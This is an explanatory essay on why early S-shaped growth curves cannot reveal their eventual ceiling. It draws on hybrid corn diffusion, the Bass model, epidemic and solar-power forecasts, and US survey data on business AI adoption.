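# Telling AI hype from real progress when growth curves look alike at the start

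## Adoption, capability and expectations: three curves that are often confused

When a new technology is growing fast and drawing loud praise, people who have to plan around it want to know whether it will become something large or disappoint. Today the question comes up most often about artificial intelligence (AI), but economists and sociologists studied it earlier in seed corn, medical equipment and household appliances. They found that the use of a successful technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near some limit. Technologies with very different futures can look alike near the bottom of the S.

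Some of the confusion comes from the word "growth", which people apply to several quantities. Adoption is how many people or firms use a technology, or how much work they do with it. Capability is what the technology can do under stated test conditions, measured, for example, by the share of a fixed set of programming problems an AI system solves. Expectations are what people believe the technology will deliver, and by when. Hype means expectations that run ahead of what the technology delivers by the stated date, so a bold forecast that comes true on time is not hype.

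Hybrid corn is a classic example of adoption, capability and expectations following different curves. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn, and the best hybrids yield more than the older, open-pollinated varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, traced the history. In 1918 Donald F. Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed the "double cross", a cross between two crosses, which made it possible to produce usable seed at a reasonable cost. The method worked, yet farmers planted very little hybrid corn for more than a decade. In 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote in the *Prairie Farmer* that nobody had such seed for sale, but that a revolution would certainly come within 10 or 15 years. Expectations were therefore high while adoption was near zero. Wallace had an interest in the matter, and founded a hybrid seed company the following year, but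 his forecast was right. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. This fifteenfold rise in adoption did not reflect a similar improvement in the seed, whose yield advantage Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put at roughly 15 to 20%.

Griliches also compared capability with adoption directly. For each area, he identified the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the older varieties in official yield tests and the year in which farmers planted 10% of their eventual hybrid acreage. The order of the areas was nearly the same by both measures (the rank correlation was 0.93), but adoption trailed by about two years on average. During those two years, someone who looked only at planted acreage would have seen little sign that hybrids were already outperforming older varieties in tests.

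Adoption can also grow before there is good evidence of capability. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, reports estimates that the number of CAT scanners in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980. The Congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this happened without formal and detailed proof that the scanners were safe and effective. Some hospitals may have bought one for status, and federal reimbursement of patients' fees covered a good part of the cost. The scanner was a major advance, and its inventors won a Nobel Prize. But its rapid adoption was weak evidence of that, because status and reimbursement would have helped to sell a worse machine too.

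### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level at time t, for instance the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The growth rate r sets how quickly the curve climbs, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At t = t0 the exponent is zero and the denominator is 2, so the inflection point of a logistic curve falls at half the ceiling, K/2.

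The slope of the curve gives a better idea of why it bends:

df/dt = r · f · (1 − f/K)

Growth depends on the level already reached, f, and on the fraction of the ceiling still to go, 1 − f/K. When f is 1% of the ceiling, the second factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. At 10% of the ceiling, the factor is still 0.9. Near the middle, the rise in f and the fall in the remaining fraction roughly cancel, so the curve is almost straight. Near the ceiling, the remaining fraction is small and growth slows towards zero.

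Griliches fitted this curve to 31 states and 132 smaller farming districts, summarising each place's history by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so he defined the start as the date when an area reached 10% of its own ceiling. The table lists five of the states to show the range, and its climbing times follow from r.

| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | r (per year) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
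|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 12.2 | 95% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

With Iowa's values, the formula gives about 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, very close to the recorded shares. The ceilings differ a good deal, even for one invention in one country, and Griliches explained much of the difference by profit. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where yields were low and variable, hybrids were profitable only on the better land or under irrigation. He did not regard a ceiling as permanent, because better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in corn acreage would move it.

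He called his choice of the logistic "somewhat arbitrary". The cumulative form of the ordinary bell curve would have fitted about equally well, and he wanted a summary of the data that was a little more sophisticated than an average. He found each ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the data on special graph paper and trying values until the points lay on a straight line. He could do this because he had data for most of each curve, from about 5% to 95% of the ceiling. A forecaster with only the first few years of data cannot do the same, because early data do not determine the ceiling.

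### Why adoption levels off

The usual explanation is that users recruit other users until few non-users are left. If the first adopter of an idea passes it on to two people, and each of them to two more, the idea spreads like an unchecked epidemic. Past the halfway mark, Rogers says, each new adopter has more trouble finding anyone who has not yet heard. Rogers admits that status and distance keep real people from mixing so freely. Griliches made a similar argument that does not depend on people talking to each other. The supply of hybrid seed could grow exponentially, but the land planted with corn could not, so growth slowed as less land remained to convert.

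Rogers also introduced the labels that marketers still use for early and late users. He sorts people by date of adoption into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). The percentages come from cutting a bell curve at whole standard deviations from the average date of adoption, so they are a convention, not a finding about people. Applying them requires knowing the whole curve, so anyone who says a technology has "reached the early majority" is guessing how many people will eventually use it.

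Frank Bass put the recruitment of users into an equation. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass related the timing of a first purchase to the number of previous buyers, and tested the idea on sales data for eleven consumer durables. The model gave good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak in those historical data. If F is the fraction of all eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

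dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the fraction who have yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they do so. The coefficient of innovation, p, is a constant tendency to adopt regardless of what others have done, perhaps because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, is how strongly existing users influence the rest, an effect that grows with F. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives an example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. At launch, potential buyers adopt at a rate of 10% per period. Once half of them own the product, the rate among the rest is 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 30%.

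Setting p to zero turns the Bass equation into the logistic, with q in place of r and a ceiling of 1. When p is above zero but below q, the inflection point comes before the halfway mark, at F = (q − p)/2q, which is about 38% in the example. When p is larger than q, the curve has no S shape. Sales are highest at launch and fall afterwards, as they do for blockbuster films.

F is a fraction of the people who will eventually adopt. The size of that group is an input to the equation, and Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating it separately, for example with a survey of buying intentions. They also warn of a success bias, because most of the past curves that forecasters borrow come from products that succeeded, so forecasts built on them tend to be favourable for any new product. The same worry applies to Rogers's view that once an idea has passed 20 or 25% adoption, it is probably impossible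 to stop it from spreading further.

Scholars who agree that adoption follows an S-shaped curve disagree about what produces it. Sociologists had explained early and late adoption of hybrid corn by personality, education, status and social environment. Griliches found that measures of this kind, such as indexes of the level of living, could not explain the differences between states, while yield per acre and the size of the corn crop per farm explained a large part. He granted that the sociologists' variables might well determine which individual farmers adopt first, and that "poor people" and "poor corn" occurred together so often that the two explanations were hard to separate. The S-shape is compatible with adoption driven by either profit or imitation, but a forecaster should study what the technology earns for its users if profit drives adoption, and who talks to whom if imitation does.

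### Why the argument does not carry over to capability

Corn land, hospitals and households are all finite, so adoption slows as the unconverted share shrinks. Capability growth does not depend on a finite pool of non-users. On a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) scored from 0 to 100%, results must level off near the top, but capability can keep improving. Once the leading systems all score close to 100%, the benchmark is too easy to measure further progress, a problem known as benchmark saturation.

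Rogers mentions in passing one good reason to expect an S-curve in capability. In psychologists' experiments on learning, the gain from each trial is proportional to the amount already learned times the amount left before the learner reaches a limit, which is the logistic equation again. But those experiments concern one learner with a fixed limit on a given task, whereas AI developers keep replacing their systems with new ones. They are more like the corn breeders, who kept replacing old hybrids with better ones; Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". AI capability may still level off, perhaps for lack of data, money or electricity, but the case for that needs evidence about those limits, which the adoption curves of other technologies don't provide.

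Two measures of AI capability are common in this debate. The time horizon, reported in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, so models can be compared even over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate. Unlike the hybrid share of corn acreage, neither measure is a share of a fixed total, and the shape of each curve depends partly on how its makers built the scale.

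### Is it real, will it continue, and how high will it go?

Whether a fast-growing technology will turn out large or disappointing depends on whether its present growth is real, whether that growth will continue, and how high it will go. These three questions require different evidence, and the answers may differ between adoption and capability.

To find out whether growth is real, we need a measurement that enthusiasm alone cannot raise. Yield trials provided one for hybrid corn, but enthusiasm alone could raise the number of CAT scanners sold.

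Whether growth will continue depends on whether its causes will persist, and a period without growth also needs explaining. Farmers in the South planted hardly any hybrid corn around 1940 because breeders did not produce good hybrids for the region until the mid-1940s. The farmers planted them once they were available. An observer in 1940 might have wrongly attributed the low adoption to stubbornness, or concluded that hybrids had no future there.

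Of the three questions, how high growth will go is the hardest to answer from the curve alone. New York and North Dakota both reached 10% of their ceilings for hybrid corn adoption in 1939. Growth was real and continued for years in both states, and North Dakota had the higher growth rate. Hybrids ended up on 95% of the corn acreage in New York and 65% in North Dakota.

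## Why the start of an S-curve does not show where it ends

Griliches could say that New York and North Dakota both reached 10% of their ceilings in 1939 because he knew the ceilings by the time he wrote. A forecaster in 1939 had only the acreage planted so far. Better forecasting methods would not have helped much, because the ceiling of a logistic curve has almost no effect on its early part.

### Two unknowns in one number

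The reason lies in the formula, f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))). Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is large, so the 1 beside it hardly matters. Leaving out the 1 gives

f(t) ≈ K · e^(−r·t0) · e^(rt)

The last factor is plain exponential growth at rate r. The ceiling K and the inflection date t0 appear only in the product K · e^(−r·t0), and early data can determine that product without determining K or t0 separately. The product stays the same if K doubles and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, or if K is a thousand times higher and the inflection point comes about ten doubling times later. Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if the available data can determine its value. To this approximation, only the growth rate is identifiable from early data, not the ceiling or the inflection date.

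The ceiling slows growth slightly even at the start. The growth rate at level f is r(1 − f/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it, so at 5% of the ceiling the rate has fallen by only 5%. To notice this, a forecaster has to know how fast growth was before it slowed. A measured rate of 0.665 a year could mean that r is 0.7 and the level is at 5% of the ceiling, or that r is 0.665 and the ceiling is still too far away to have a noticeable effect.

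### A worked example

Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 and have an r of 0.7 a year, so each doubles about once a year at first. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. The last column of the table shows an exponential with the same r and no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
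| 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| 6 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 73.2 | 213 | 270 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 523 | 1,097 |

The inflection points come 3.3 years apart, after 6.6 and 9.9 years. Exponential growth at this rate also takes 3.3 years to multiply the level by ten, which is the ratio of the two ceilings.

If each reading has a typical error of 10%, a reading of 7.9 in year three is no evidence for either logistic curve, because the two differ by only about 6%. They differ by 14% in year four and 28% in year five, and only in year five would a single reading usually show which curve is right. By then the lower curve has reached a quarter of its ceiling.

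Even this is too favourable, because it assumes the forecaster knows that r is exactly 0.7 and the starting level exactly 1. In practice, forecasters have to estimate both from the same readings, and an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can closely match the early part of the S-curve. An exponential that starts at 1.01 and grows at 0.68 a year stays within 2% of the ceiling-100 curve at every annual reading up to year three. One that starts at 1.04 and grows at 0.65 stays within about 7% up to year five. With errors of 10%, six annual readings would therefore not show that growth was slowing.

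### Finding the ceiling of a logistic curve

Finding the ceiling of a growth curve is harder than telling whether the curve is logistic or exponential. Someone can be certain that growth will level off, because nothing grows forever, and still not know at what level it will stop.

The mathematician John D. Cook simulated the harder problem in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025). Cook took 16 points from part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Cook then used a standard fitting program to fit a logistic curve to these points and estimate its ceiling.

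| Data run from −5 to | Level reached (share of ceiling) | Range of fitted ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | program found no solution |
| 0 | 50% | program found no solution |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

The failure in the first row is expected because at the far left of the curve the errors are several times larger than the level. In the second row, at time 0, the errors are only a tenth of the level, but the program still failed. It stopped after 800 attempts, so this does not prove that no estimate exists. But a reader of Cook's post tried a Bayesian method, which always returns some range of plausible values, on 10,000 points from the left end of the curve. It put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01, close to the true value of 1. The ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined because a change in one could offset a change in the other,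 leaving the product K · e^(−r·t0) nearly the same.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough treatment of the problem. A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, and the logistic is the best-known kind. The paper distinguishes backcasting, which is fitting a curve to a complete set of data, from forecasting, where the missing data are in the future. Sigmoids backcast very well, which gives forecasters unearned confidence. Early data are sensitive to the growth rate and barely sensitive to the ceiling, while data after the inflection point are sensitive to the ceiling and barely sensitive to the growth rate. Forecasts therefore tend to be poor until the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

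The errors also tend to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. Theodore Modis, who has fitted logistic curves for decades and defends their use, similarly warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make the bias worse.

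The statisticians Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to U.S. census counts from 1790 to 1910, and it matched them remarkably well. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, their curve put the limit at about 200 million, which the population passed in 1968. The 1910 census had counted about 92 million people, so the predicted limit was little more than twice the latest count. Pearl later estimated a limit of 2 billion for the world's population, which passed it by 1930.

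Forecasters have predicted the peak of oil production too early more than once. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that output would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 in the world. American output did peak around 1970, though shale drilling later raised it above that level. World output kept growing, as more and more papers predicted that it would soon peak. Sandberg and colleagues point out that these forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite. Not all of them fitted a sigmoid directly, so their record is not a clean test of that method.

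A fitted inflection point close to the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports such inflection points from S-curves fitted to AI time horizons. Another reason to doubt any such fit is that logistic growth passes quickly through its middle and spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so, as Sandberg and colleagues remark, halfway up is in a sense the least likely place to be.

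### The form of the slowdown is unknown as well

So far the curve has been logistic by assumption, with only its three numbers in doubt. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this assumption does much of the work in a forecast. They write growth in a more general way:

df/dt = r · H(f) · f

H is the damping function, which describes how growth weakens as the level f rises. It equals 1 when f is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling K. For the logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 − f/K, so growth starts to weaken immediately, though only slightly at first. Real processes need not follow this pattern.

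One of their alternatives is H(f) = min(1, 2 − 2f/K), the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2f/K. H stays at 1 until the level reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Growth is therefore perfectly exponential up to halfway, without the faint trace of the ceiling found in the early part of a logistic curve. Two such curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until the level reaches 0.5, so even infinitely many error-free measurements before then could not tell them apart.

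Passing the inflection point does not always make the ceiling clear either. In another example, several curves are identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5, after which growth slows at different rates. Calculated from the given slopes, their ceilings range from 0.67 to 1. The usual rule that the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point holds only if the curve is symmetrical around that point.

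Two growth curves can start alike and end differently when their early and late parts have different causes. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. In one version, 80% of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in the large group is immune, but they take ten days to become infectious. With suitable settings for the small group, the two epidemics have the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The same could happen with a new product. Its first users are those Rogers called innovators and early adopters, and if the majority have different needs, sales to the first group don't help predict sales to the second.

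A curve can fit the data closely and still have the wrong form. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, a study of tumour growth models, a logistic curve fitted to data from a different model accounted for 99.8% of the variation, but it put the growth rate at 1.21 when the true value was 1. Forecasters who choose a logistic curve because it has only three parameters to estimate get a definite ceiling, but much of that precision comes from their choice of curve rather than the data.

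### Trying to forecast the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a good test of these arguments because new figures arrive daily and the outcome is known within weeks. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown three days later. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines what the case numbers up to 29 March implied about the peak.

In their model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. At the start, each infected person infects R0 others on average, and under confinement this number gradually falls to R0 · p/(p + q). If this is below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is above 1, growth slows but continues exponentially at a lower rate until the virus begins to run out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases. With the median values from the Spanish data, the doubling time is 1.7 days before confinement and about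 a month afterwards. Someone watching the curve during that change would have seen it flatten sharply, although no peak was near.

The model fitted the Spanish data well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. This does not make the forecast wrong, because events with a 26% probability do happen, and the government added to those measures on 30 March, one day after the data end, by closing all non-essential businesses.

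Castro and colleagues tested how much of the uncertainty came from poor records by fitting the model to error-free case numbers they had generated from the model itself, using settings under which confinement fails. The fit still gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed, and the possible case numbers still varied widely. Even with perfect data, then, the fit showed fairly clearly whether there would be a peak, but not how many people would be infected by a given date. They also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

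The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto gave similar results. The method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect the outbreak's three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they had occurred. The second wave turned on 24 May, but the estimate of its maximum number of cases took several more days to settle. It was 223 with data up to 25 May, 271 with data up to 29 May, and about 249 from 2 June onwards.

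At least one forecast of a turning point has been correct. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that the forecast was completed on 10 April 2022 and the turning point came on 13 April. This is consistent with the view of Castro and colleagues, who accept that reliable prediction is possible over a short horizon. But a forecast three days ahead is not much help to someone who wants to know the ceiling while the level is still at 5% of it.

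### What can break the deadlock

Precise data are the obvious remedy, and in principle three readings are enough if the curve is truly logistic. Let u0, u1 and u2 be the reciprocals (one divided by the reading) of three readings taken at equal intervals. Then

K = (u0 + u2 − 2·u1) / (u0·u2 − u1²)

The curve with a ceiling of 100 has values of 1, 1.9935 and 3.9350 in years 0, 1 and 2, and the formula correctly gives 100. If the middle reading is 1% too high, the formula gives a ceiling of 35. If it is 1% too low, the result is negative, which means that the percentage growth rate appears to be rising and the data show no ceiling.

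*A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* defines a quantity as structurally identifiable if perfect and unlimited data would determine it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) shows that the ceiling of a more flexible S-curve with two extra shape parameters is too. Practical identifiability depends on the data one actually has, and the ceiling is much harder to estimate from limited data. When *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tested logistic growth with readings from only the early and middle part of the curve, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

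More readings reduce random error, but slowly. In the worked example, if r and the starting level are unknown, it would take nearly 200 independent readings at each annual date to tell the curve with a ceiling of 100 from an exponential by year three. Taking more readings also doesn't help with an error that they all share, such as one caused by a badly worded survey question.

Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 fits to simulated data to find out how much of an S-curve is needed to estimate its ceiling. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives a rule of thumb: if the data cover at least half the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. That is accurate enough to be useful. *Forecasting* (2020) attributes to some researchers the view that no estimate made before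 the midpoint can be trusted, and the rule contradicts this only in so far as it accepts data that just reach the midpoint. But forecasters cannot know that their data cover half the curve unless they know the ceiling. The fitted curve is a poor guide to where the midpoint is, because early fits tend to put it near the present wherever it really is.

Modis compensates for the low bias by fitting the curve several times, with different weights on the data, and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considers within the expected range of error. He says such forecasts hold only while the kinds of events that shaped the past data continue. For example, a new competitor does not necessarily upset a sales forecast if competitors have been arriving all along, but an unprecedented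 event can.

Comparable past curves can help by supplying the growth rate or the form of the slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues tested the value of knowing the growth rate by estimating a logistic curve's ceiling from five noisy readings taken before its inflection point. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, against a true value of 1. The improvement is smaller than these averages suggest, because the method assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, which already averages to the true value, and because single estimates varied more when the growth rate was known. Past curves also have to be alike to be useful, but values of r ranged from 0.36 to 1.02 across the five states in Griliches's table, which all adopted the same invention.

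Knowing the ceiling from outside the data helps most, because it separates the two unknowns in the product K · e^(−r·t0). If we know that the ceiling in the worked example is 100, the starting level and growth rate give an inflection date of 6.6 years. Using a growth rate of 0.68 instead of 0.7 moves that date by only about ten weeks. Outside knowledge of the inflection date helps in the same way. For the Zika outbreak in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used the yearly scarcity of mosquitoes from May onward to limit when the turning point could come. Assuming a date close to the real one greatly improved the estimate of the outbreak's final size.

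Often, though, outside knowledge gives only an upper limit. A disease cannot infect more people than exist, and a product sold one to a household cannot reach more than every household, but either may stop far short. Limits that look physical may also move. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that Pearl and others proposed a succession of carrying capacities for humanity, and that the world's population surpassed them all.

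### "It will flatten soon" and "it will go on"

Exponential growth that depends on finite resources must end, but it may not end soon. A sceptic may argue that this growth will end soon because all exponential growth ends, but the conclusion does not follow. In the worked example, we would expect a reading of 8 in year three whether growth ends at 100 or at 1,000.

Steady exponential growth is about equally likely whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a thousand times, so seeing it should hardly change anyone's opinion about which is true. A logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling has slowed too little for most measurements to detect, and a process with a sudden limit does not slow at all until it reaches that limit. Steady growth is evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but only if the slowdown would be gradual.

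The ambiguity matters more the further ahead one needs to look. If growth is of this general kind, a planner in year three can use either 14 or 16 as the estimate for year four without being far wrong. For year ten, the estimates are 92, 523 and 1,097, and the first three years of data give almost no basis for choosing among them.

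## What adoption curves have predicted, and what AI adoption figures show

Manufacturers must decide how many factories to build before a product reaches its inflection point, so marketing researchers have made early forecasts for decades despite these difficulties. Many have used the Bass model, in which people adopt partly of their own accord and partly because others already have. Its record shows roughly how large the errors are in practice and which way they tend to go.

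### The record of the Bass model

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass's model matched the sales peaks of eleven products well, but he already knew their sales histories, so this was closer to backcasting than to forecasting. Sales here means first purchases, which peak at the adoption curve's inflection point, where the curve is steepest. Bass also made a genuine long-range forecast for colour television.

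Later work confirmed that the shape recurs. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the model as an empirical generalisation, a pattern that has repeated across many products and services in many countries. That is a good reason to expect the next successful product to follow an S-curve, but it doesn't help much in predicting how high the curve will rise.

Forecasts from early sales did worse. Heeler and Hustad (1980) applied the model internationally in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables* and found that it was unstable with limited data and systematically predicted the sales peak too early. *Beyond diffusion* lists inaccurate forecasts before the peak as one of the model's well-known limitations.

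The most careful study of these errors is *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, by Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997). In earlier studies, they noticed, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period with data. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and kept adding later observations to see how the estimates changed. On average, when the number of adopters in the data rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the coefficient of imitation q fell by about 10% and the coefficient of innovation p rose by about 15%. For example, if 20% of households own a product and the fitted ceiling is 25%, the ceiling will rise to about 26% once 22% of households own it.

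A changing market could have caused this drift, since a growing population, for example, raises the true ceiling. To test this, Van den Bulte and Lilien also fitted the Bass model to artificial data generated from the model itself. The estimates drifted by about as much, even though the model was correct for these data. Under conditions typical of marketing, the fit could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. As with the ceiling of a logistic curve, the data contain too little information to separate the parameters, so a low ceiling with strong imitation fits about as well as a high ceiling with weak imitation.

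For six innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters for influences that the basic model leaves out, and the estimates drifted more than before. They concluded that the errors were large enough to make long-term prediction with such models problematic.

The underestimate of the ceiling grows when the data are noisier, when there are fewer observations, and when the last observation is further below the ceiling. Early forecasts have all three problems, so their ceilings may be more than 20% too low, an error that could matter even to someone who only wants to know whether a technology will turn out large or small.

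Early estimates of the ceiling can also be too high. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of the error depends on the skew of the data. When sales have a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows for, the estimated ceiling falls as observations accumulate. For hybrid corn it fell only slightly, from 100% of the market with 11 observations to 96% with 14. A forecaster therefore can't correct an early estimate simply by adding a fifth to it.

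Forecasters can also ignore the early data and borrow p and q from similar products launched earlier. Four such methods all tended to produce large percentage errors for consumer electronics sold in the United States.

### Solar power and nuclear power

Official projections of solar power also levelled off too early, even without a fitted S-curve. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections for each energy source in its annual World Energy Outlook. In the 2002 to 2010 editions, it projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from the campaign group Greenpeace. The world actually added 50 GW that year.

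The IEA kept making the same mistake. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, who plotted the agency's successive outlooks against actual additions. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest additions, then projected that additions would stay at about that level. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the agency's 2018 baseline scenario had additions declining steadily until 2035.

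Additions are the slope of the curve of total capacity, and an S-curve reaches its inflection point when its slope stops rising. By projecting constant additions year after year, the IEA in effect kept placing the inflection point in the present, as the logistic fits of Sandberg and colleagues did in their simulated epidemic. The error grows quickly, even though the assumption may look cautious. If additions actually grow by 30% a year, a projection that holds them flat underestimates annual additions by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

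The IEA replies that these scenarios assess where present policies lead and are not forecasts. Policies did change. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* covers the agency's forecasts for all renewables, not solar alone, between 2020 and 2022. The IEA attributed its record revision in 2022 to the energy crisis and the policies that followed, which nobody could have predicted from a growth curve in 2020. The defence is weaker for the solar projections as a whole, because unforeseen policies should have made some of them too high. The agency's projections of total energy demand, however, were largely accurate, according to a study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 described in pv magazine. Total demand changes slowly, so assuming that next year will resemble this one leads to smaller errors.

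Nuclear power's growth slowed sharply, so the solar record doesn't justify distrusting every forecast of a slowdown. World nuclear capacity grew from less than 1 GW in 1960 to about 100 GW in the late 1970s and 300 GW in the late 1980s. Then growth nearly stopped, and in 2024 capacity was still below 400 GW. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency had expected several thousand gigawatts by 2000, roughly ten times the actual figure. Growth slowed as construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had assumed, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened public opposition, none of which was visible in the growth curve of the early 1970s.

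### Survivor bias

Published adoption curves are little help in estimating how often fast early growth leads to lasting success, because of the success bias, also called survivor bias, that Lilien and colleagues warn about. A product that disappears after two years leaves too short a sales history to fit a curve to, and few people have a reason to publish the data.

Suppose 100 new products grow fast for two years, then 30 reach wide use and 70 stall. A collection of completed S-curves will contain only the 30, so a reader may conclude that fast starters usually succeed, even though 70% of them stalled. To estimate the success rate correctly, a forecaster would need a list of all the products that were growing fast after two years, drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. A list of precedents for AI that consists of electricity, the telephone and the internet has the same fault, because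 it leaves out technologies that grew fast and then stalled.

The Bass equation makes the problem harder to notice. It assumes that nobody who adopts a product gives it up, and F, the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, always rises to 1 if p is above zero. The equation can represent failure only as a small number of eventual adopters, and the forecaster has to supply that number. A good fit to past successes is therefore no evidence of how likely a new product is to succeed.

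### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, provides some of the most frequent figures on AI adoption. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover the use of AI in any business function, and that change alone raised the share to about 18%.

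Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results under the broader wording. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 19.5% in early May 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It rose 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks, so growth sped up. In October the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%.

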